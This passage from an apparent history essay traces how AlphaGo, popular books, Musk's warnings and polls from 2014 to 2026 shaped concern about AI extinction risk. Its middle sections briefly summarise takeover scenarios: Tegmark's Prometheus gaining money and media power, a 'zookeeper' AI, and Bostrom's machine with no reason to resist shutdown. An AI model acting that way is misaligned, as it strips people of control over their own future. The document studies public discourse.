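Of the 188 passages on issues and opinions, 58 were about the future of jobs and 33 about side effects such as errors and misuse. Killer robots had 12 passages, compared with 22 for films about AI. There is no category for extinction or loss of control. Some of the 97 passages he filed as general opinions may mention them, but the subject was clearly minor. Because his sample starts only ten weeks before the match, it shows what the papers discussed afterwards but not how the match changed their coverage.

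Some Koreans were unimpressed by the enthusiasm. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" but that the country had trained too few engineers for it.

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. The authorities stopped Chinese websites from showing the match live. Two months later, the State Council published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan includes passages on safety and ethics, but its main subject is national strength. Bostrom had feared a race between countries because it leaves the leader less time for caution. By his reasoning, the match may have made the danger worse in the places where it impressed people most.

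### Kissinger hears about Go

In June 2018, Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state in the 1970s, published an essay about AI in *The Atlantic* at the age of 95. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, he traced his interest to a conference three years earlier. He was about to skip the session on AI when the speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge champions at Go. The idea of a machine that taught itself made him wonder if human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not understand.

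He worried that AI might produce results nobody intended, as when Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to be friendly, turned racist. He also worried that it might change how people think, as AlphaGo had changed Go from a game that taught players about life into one that is only about winning. Finally, he worried that AI might reach good answers it could not explain, leaving societies to live by decisions they don't understand. He proposed a presidential commission to develop a national vision.

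Kissinger's first worry resembles Bostrom's, but he gives a different reason for it. He expected a machine to misread its instructions because it lacks context, so a better-informed machine would be safer. Bostrom's machine understands what its makers meant but has no reason to act on it. Kissinger also wrote that AI, unlike ordinary automation, "establishes its own objectives". AlphaGo is a bad example of this, since DeepMind chose its objective and the program pursued nothing else. He came closer to Bostrom's argument when he asked whether AlphaGo's "single-minded insistence on prevailing" characterises all AI.

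Kissinger's essay in *The Atlantic* was mainly about the end of an age in which human reason explained the world, and it mentioned extinction only as science fiction. Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, read it as claiming that a technology rooted in the Enlightenment was overtaking the Enlightenment's philosophy. Readers who knew nothing of MIRI could take the essay seriously because Kissinger wrote it, and he spent much of his last years on AI. In August 2018 Congress created a commission on AI, but asked it for advice on national security rather than the philosophical inquiry Kissinger wanted.

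### Three more bestsellers

In 2014, *Superintelligence* was almost the only popular book on AI catastrophe. By 2018, general readers had a choice of books on the subject, including Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, which argued that such fears were overblown.

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian who had sold millions of copies of *Sapiens*, published *Homo Deus* in English in 2016. He mentions a scenario much like the paperclip maximiser, in which a machine told to calculate pi turns the universe into a computer. But he spends far more of the book on a danger that arises even if the machines work as intended. He uses AlphaGo as an example of intelligence separating from consciousness. Economies and armies need people's abilities, he argues, and have valued their feelings only because nothing without feelings could do the work. Once algorithms can, most people may form a "useless class",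 while the rest let software choose their doctors, partners and politicians because it chooses better. His argument closely resembles the passage by Theodore Kaczynski that had disturbed Bill Joy in 1998.

*Homo Deus* reached more people than any other book covered here, but it leaves out steps 4 and 5. In Harari's account, the machines have no need to resist shutdown because nobody wants to switch them off. *The Guardian* headed its review "how data will destroy human freedom", a fair summary that has nothing to do with extinction. Bill Gates, writing about the book on his blog, was mostly interested in what people would do with their lives if machines met all their needs.

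Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is the closest of the three to Bostrom. It opens with a story about a secret team in a technology company that builds an AI called Prometheus. The AI earns money doing small online jobs, then makes films, founds companies, runs news channels and finally puts its owners in charge of the world. Unlike Urban's Turry, Prometheus stays under its makers' control, so the first danger readers meet is a few people having too much power. Tegmark discusses loss of control and instrumental convergence later in the book. He divides the problem into getting AI to learn our goals, adopt them, and keep them as it improves.

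The largest difference is in mood. Bostrom asked how to avoid disaster, while Tegmark asks his readers which future they want. He describes twelve, from a benevolent dictator to a "zookeeper" AI that keeps a few humans as we keep animals, and admits that each has features many people would hate. He also devotes a chapter to lawyers, soldiers and workers before turning to superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who appears in the book as an ally, reviewed it for *Nature*. Harari reviewed it for *The Guardian*, under a headline that included "we are ignoring the AI apocalypse". Barack Obama put it on his list of favourite books of 2018.

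The book ends with a conference that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held in January 2017 at Asilomar, where Horvitz's sceptical panel had met eight years before. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Thirteen concern ethics and values, such as privacy, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. Five are about the longer term. One is that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another is that AI that improves itself should be strictly controlled. The last, that superintelligence should serve all humanity, is nearly the same as Bostrom's "common good principle".

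In 2017, a gathering that included leading industry researchers endorsed principles reflecting concerns that the 2009 panel had mostly wanted to play down. The attendees had chosen to come to a conference on beneficial AI, so they were more sympathetic to these concerns than the field as a whole. The principles were not binding, and laboratories continued developing AI after California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

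Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, opened *AI Superpowers* (2018) with AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, which he called China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred America into the space race. He wrote that more than 280 million Chinese people had watched AlphaGo's earlier match against Lee Sedol. He argued that most of deep learning's great discoveries had been made and that the advantage now lay with whoever could apply them, which favoured China because of its data and ruthless entrepreneurs.

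Kai-Fu Lee discusses Bostrom's fears but sets them aside, because he thinks human-level AI would take several more breakthroughs as large as deep learning. He thinks the real crisis will come from machines that do exactly what their owners want, because AI could technically do 40% to 50% of American jobs within about fifteen years. Lee ran a venture capital fund with investments in Chinese AI companies, so he stood to gain if people believed him about China. But he was also a researcher who had worked in the field since the 1980s, and his view of the risk was probably closer to the average researcher's than Tegmark's was.

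### Musk and the governors

Musk did more than any of these writers to keep extinction in the news. On 15 July 2017, he told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked them to regulate it before anything went wrong. He said governments usually regulate after a lot of bad things have happened, which would be too late with AI. He thought people would not react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. When Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, asked what rules he had in mind beyond slowing down, Musk suggested that governments start by finding out what was going on.

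Eight days later Mark Zuckerberg, answering questions on Facebook Live during a barbecue, called such talk "pretty irresponsible" and said that AI would soon save lives by diagnosing diseases and preventing car accidents. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that "His understanding of the subject is limited." Neither man discussed the steps of the argument. They were also talking about different things, since self-driving cars can save lives even if a superintelligence would be dangerous.

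Musk's statements became shorter and stronger. In August 2017 he tweeted that AI was vastly more of a risk than North Korea, and in September that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. War between countries is a different danger from loss of control, and closer to the concerns of the Korean and Chinese governments. At a festival in Texas in March 2018 he said that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, without the "potentially" he had used in his 2014 tweet. That September he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow down and that nobody had listened.

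### How much was AlphaGo's doing?

Interest in AI policy certainly rose after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The link is clear in South Korea, where the president credited AlphaGo within two days. It is weaker in China, whose national AI plan was so large that officials must have begun it well before Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo. Elsewhere, the match was one of several impressive results, and governments could see what Google and Facebook were already earning from the same methods.

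But new interest in AI did not bring much new concern about extinction. In October 2016 a White House report on the future of AI concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Researchers' views hardly changed either. Those who answered Grace's survey in the months after the match rated the danger about as high as the most-cited scientists had in Bostrom's survey. Twitter users already linked AI with existential risk by 2015, the year before the match, and experts' warnings became a distinct theme in the leading French newspapers that year.

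AlphaGo did not create the other worries about AI either. The estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation dates from 2013, and the open letter on autonomous weapons from July 2015. Concern about bias grew from software that courts and employers were already using. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program for predicting reoffending wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

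The timing of coverage in American newspapers also suggests that AlphaGo did not cause the rise. Chuan and colleagues found that articles about ethics and threats increased most in 2018, two years after the match. On 17 March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The next evening an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Governor Ducey, who had welcomed Uber's cars to the state and asked Musk what there was to regulate, suspended the company's tests eight days later.

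## What did the public believe?

In 2016 the polling company YouGov twice asked British adults about AI and the end of humanity. In the first poll, for the British Science Association, 36% thought that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. In the second, 5% put robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. People could accurately quote these figures to support opposite claims about whether the public was frightened.

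The question in the first poll was about AI alone and gave no date or odds, so someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could reasonably call AI a threat. In the second poll, people chose up to three causes from a list. The most common choices were nuclear war (38%), climate change (31%), a pandemic (27%) and a meteor strike (26%), according to YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause*. People who feared AI but feared three other causes more would be counted in the 36% but not in the 5%, which could explain the whole gap.

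In the second poll, some people gave both kinds of answer. YouGov also asked which dangers the government should plan for, and 27% chose threats from robots or AI, a figure it published when it repeated the poll in 2022. So at least 22% of the sample wanted the government to prepare for a danger they had left out of their top three. Only 2% of respondents expected humanity to die out within 100 years, and 30% thought it never would.

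The two polls, with figures of 36% and 5%, can't show whether AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol raised or lowered the fear of AI. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported the first poll on 11 March, when AlphaGo had played two of the five games. The people polled therefore couldn't have known that it would win the match, and most of them probably answered before it began. The exact days are hard to establish because the association did not link to the full survey, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). YouGov carried out the second poll, of 1,581 adults, on 11 and 12 September, six months after the match, according to Field's *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes*.

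### Five American polls and no trend

In December 2014, a few weeks after Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed. Among all adults, 27% said AI "probably would" end humanity and 50% said it "probably would not". YouGov's headline, *Four out of ten under-30s*, referred only to younger adults.

The following spring, Monmouth University in New Jersey telephoned 1,005 adults and asked how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Of those polled, 16% were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, a total of 44%. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists two more polls from the next three years, and Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a longer survey for GovAI in June 2018.

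| Date | Pollster | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | YouGov | Whether full AI would end humanity, as Hawking warned | 27% "probably would" |
| March–April 2015 | Monmouth University | How worried they were about a threat to the human race | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| 2017 | Morning Consult | Whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% agreed |
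| 2018 | Brookings Institution | Whether AI is a threat to humans | 32% said it is |
| June 2018 | GovAI | The long-run effect of human-level AI | 34% bad, including 12% "extremely bad" |

If the last column were a single series, fear of AI would have nearly doubled in about three years and then fallen sharply in 2018. That drop would be strange, because newspapers were printing more about the dangers of AI in 2018, the year of Cambridge Analytica and the fatal Uber crash, than they had before.

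Question wording is a much better explanation. YouGov asked what would probably happen, while Monmouth asked about worry, and people often worry about things they don't expect to happen, such as a house fire. Monmouth also asked its question right after others about armed drones that choose which buildings to attack, robots that give patients medicine, and machines in charge of nuclear safety, which may have led people to report more worry.

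Morning Consult asked people whether they agreed with a statement close to what Musk had said at MIT in 2014, and many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Only 32% of the same sample opposed AI research, so at least 18% agreed that AI was the greatest existential threat to humanity without opposing research into it. Some of them may have seen research as the way to make AI safe. Others had probably not thought about it for long.

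The polls conflict on which age group was more worried. In 2014 YouGov found 38% of under-30s expecting the worst, but only 17% of over-65s. Four months later Monmouth found older people slightly more worried, with 49% of those aged 55 and over against 42% of those under 35. YouGov's question mentioned Hawking, and perhaps young people were more willing to agree with him, but nobody seems to have tested this.

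People also understood "artificial intelligence" in different ways. In a 2017 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 79% said that AI was having a positive impact on life. In a 2015 Monmouth poll, only 11% said that AI would do more good than harm. Gallup asked about AI that people already lived with, while Monmouth asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" it.

### What people expected of human-level AI

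Zhang and Dafoe's survey is the most useful of the five because they defined the machine they were asking about as one that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. They then asked 2,000 respondents to choose one long-run outcome for humanity. 5% chose extremely good, 21% on balance good, 21% neutral, 22% on balance bad, and 12% extremely bad, which the question described as possibly including human extinction. Another 18% did not know.

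The 12% and the 9% that AI researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome are different quantities, so their closeness doesn't show that the two groups nearly agreed. The researchers divided 100% among the outcomes, so their 9% is an average probability. Members of the public could choose only one outcome, so the 12% is a share of people. Somebody who saw a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a wonderful future would have chosen the wonderful future and not been counted in the 12%.

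To compare the two groups, Zhang and Dafoe scored the outcomes from −2 to 2. The public averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08. Both averages are close to neutral, with the public slightly pessimistic, a much less dramatic result than either percentage suggests.

The larger gap was about timing. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of human-level AI by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers by the method Grace's team had used for researchers, the public gave a 50% chance by 2026 and the researchers by 2061. Grace's team had set a stricter standard, requiring machines to beat all humans at every task, but that can't explain much of a 35-year gap. In a pilot survey in July 2017, Zhang and Dafoe had asked only about a machine as capable as an average person, and the median answer was a 44% chance by 2027. The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a similar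 gap between readers of a news article about AI, whose median date was 2039, and experts, whose median was 2061.

Near the end of 2026, machines still can't do most manual jobs as well as an ordinary worker, so the public's forecast was too early. The researchers' forecast was probably too late, and by 2023 they had brought it forward to 2047. The public may have been closer partly by luck, since many people probably had no clear idea what machines still lacked in 2018. That year a House of Lords committee complained that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". *Scary Robots*, a study of public responses to AI, quotes the remark with some sympathy.

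Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey expected human-level AI within ten years and thought on average that it would do slightly more harm than good, but they mostly did not give priority to the control problem. According to AI Impacts' summary, they thought surveillance and cyberattacks were likely to cause trouble but did not treat AI with the wrong values, or critical failures of AI systems, as priorities. They were about as likely to support developing human-level AI (31%) as to oppose it (27%).

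### The same question, asked again

Our World in Data has pointed out that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare because most surveys are run only once. But two questions from these years were repeated exactly, one in Britain and one in the United States.

YouGov put its British extinction question again in January 2022, to 1,747 adults, and in the middle of 2023.

| Britain | September 2016 | January 2022 | May–June 2023 |
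|---|---|---|---|
| Put robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Wanted government plans for threats from robots or AI | 27% | 43% | 64% |

The figure in the first row changes by only two points in more than five years, which is little more than rounding and sampling error could produce. That period includes Tegmark's and Harari's books, the Facebook chatbot scare and all of Musk's louder warnings. The figure then rises ten points in about 16 months. YouGov (2023) noted that AI was the only cause on the list to have risen in the 15 months before the 2023 poll.

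ChatGPT came out in between, as did warnings from Hinton and others. Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events* reports that YouGov conducted its interviews on 31 May and 1 June 2023. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction on 30 May, so it was in the headlines when people answered.

Answers to this question are very sensitive to news. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, YouGov reported that the share naming nuclear war had risen 18 points within weeks, to 61%. By June 2023 it had fallen to 55%. Some of the 17% for AI may have been a similar spike. Even then, Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetimes.

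The second row suggests that public opinion about AI changed before ChatGPT. Support for government planning against threats from AI rose by 16 points between 2016 and 2022, the largest change for any danger on the list, and larger than the 11 points that the coronavirus added for pandemics. The pandemic probably made people keener on planning in general, but that can't be the whole reason, since support for planning for nuclear war rose only three points. Concern about AI does seem to have grown slowly during these years, and the warnings are one possible cause, along with self-driving cars, smart speakers and Cambridge Analytica.

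Monmouth University (2023) repeated its earlier poll in January 2023 with 805 adults. The share worried about AI as a threat to the human race had risen from 44% to 55%. Monmouth gave margins of error of 3.1 points for the first poll and 5.7 for the second, so the margin on the difference is roughly √(3.1² + 5.7²), or 6.5 points. The 11-point rise is well outside that margin.

The other answers barely changed between 2015 and 2023. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought it would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Americans had become more worried about extinction, but no gloomier about AI in general. Monmouth asked only twice, so its figures can't establish whether the rise in worry about extinction came in 2016, in 2022 or evenly in between. The British figures suggest that much of it came late, if American and British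 opinion moved together.

People who worked on AI risk seem to have missed the earlier polling on public concern. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce such risks, called the figure "surprisingly high" in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). Monmouth had published 44% for a similar question eight years earlier.

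### Where opinion stands in 2026

On 30 September 2026 Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Like Monmouth, Quinnipiac polled by telephone and used a four-point scale, so its poll is the closest thing to a third reading after Monmouth's 44% and 55%. The polls aren't fully comparable, because "concerned" is a milder word than "worried" and "could potentially" makes the statement easier to agree with. But these differences seem too small to explain a gap of 18 points, particularly as the share who were very concerned was more than double the share who were very worried in Monmouth's 2015 poll.

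In the same month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure ten points lower. The gap gives a rough idea of how much results vary by pollster.

YouGov also repeated its 2023 question about the end of the human race. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. In 2015 or 2018, this was not seen as a left-wing worry. Musk's move to the right and AI companies' closeness to the government may have contributed to the change, though the poll can't show whether they did.

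People still choose AI less often than nuclear war or climate change when they have to pick from several dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans the "up to three" question (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. The British result two years earlier was almost identical.

People mention AI even less often when they have no list to choose from. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 people in Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. The estimate for climate change was 58%, well above its score on YouGov's list, so the open question did not lower every answer. Rethink Priorities suggested that the idea of AI causing extinction may not occur to people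 until somebody mentions it, though they then find it plausible, or that people may think of it but fear looking silly. Yudkowsky had complained about that fear in 2017, but it would be a little surprising if it were still the main reason after so many famous scientists had spoken up.

Estimates of probability are even less stable. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First offered Americans six possible answers about the risk that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median was 1%. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked for the probability by 2100 and got a median of 15%. Opinion probably didn't change that much between the two polls, both of which AI Impacts lists. Most people have no number in mind, so their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

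Americans have turned against AI more broadly, and this finding holds across different question wordings. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited had been about two to one. Wording still affected the results, since many people chose a middle answer when a pollster offered one, as 37% did in Pew's survey.

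Roser left out every poll based on a panel that anybody can join, because the results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. That rule would exclude all of YouGov's polls, whose respondents come from an opt-in panel, and leave Monmouth's as almost the only evidence on extinction from 2014 to 2018. This is too strict for measuring change. If the same sort of people join the panel each time, its errors will stay roughly the same, and a rise from 7% to 17% will still be evidence of a change in opinion. The possible errors are a good reason, though, not to take the 5%, or the 36%, as an exact share of the British public.

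### Who had heard the argument?

No pollster in these years asked people whether they had heard of Bostrom, superintelligence or the paperclip maximiser. Nor did anyone measure fear of extinction by AI before the warnings began, since YouGov ran its first American poll on the subject in response to Hawking. In the closest earlier poll, from 1987, 39% of Americans said that AI would do more harm than good. Monmouth asked the same question in 2015 and got 42%. The share who expected more good than harm had fallen from 20% to 11%, but the share who expected more harm was about the same before the books and tweets as after them.

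Monmouth asked how much people had heard about recent developments in AI. Only 12% had heard a lot, 53% a little and 35% nothing. Three in ten did not know the term "artificial intelligence". Of those who had heard a lot, 44% were worried, against 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If the warnings had been what frightened people, those who had heard the most should have been the most worried. People who had heard nothing made up about 37% of the worried, and people who had heard a lot made up 12%.

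This is the clearest sign that much of the worry came from sources other than the argument. The evidence is inconclusive, because someone could hear Hawking's remark on the evening news and still feel they had heard nothing about "developments". But it fits the results of Obozintsev's experiment, in which students thought of Skynet after reading about insurance fees. Monmouth described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", and people could answer a question about that from having seen a *Terminator* film.

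Worry also varied by education. It was reported by 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school and 28% of college graduates. Bostrom's readers, and probably Urban's, were mostly in the second group. Women were slightly more worried than men. Kate Crawford may well have been right that the loudest voices warning about AI belonged to affluent white men, but worry was most common among people with the least schooling. Zhang and Dafoe also found that men and people with high incomes were more likely than others to support building human-level AI.

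A poll of this size could hardly have detected the effect of the blogs. Urban's posts had a reported 2.5 million readers in their first year. Even if every reader had been a different American adult, which is far too generous an assumption, they would have made up about 1% of roughly 245 million adults, or ten people in Monmouth's sample. Turning all ten from calm to worried would have raised the national figure by one point, and Monmouth's margin of error was three. The readers in Alexander's experiment moved by only half a point on a ten-point scale. The remarks by Musk and Hawking reached many more people, but with far less explanation.

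Many people who accept the arguments' conclusion today still don't hold the views that lead to it. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about harm from humans using AI or from autonomous AI agents, and 52% chose the humans while 33% chose the agents. In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 Americans for Yahoo, and Android Central reported the result under a headline that most of them think AI will destroy humanity one day. But 61% of the same people thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, at least one in ten respondents expected AI to destroy humanity without ever surpassing human intelligence.
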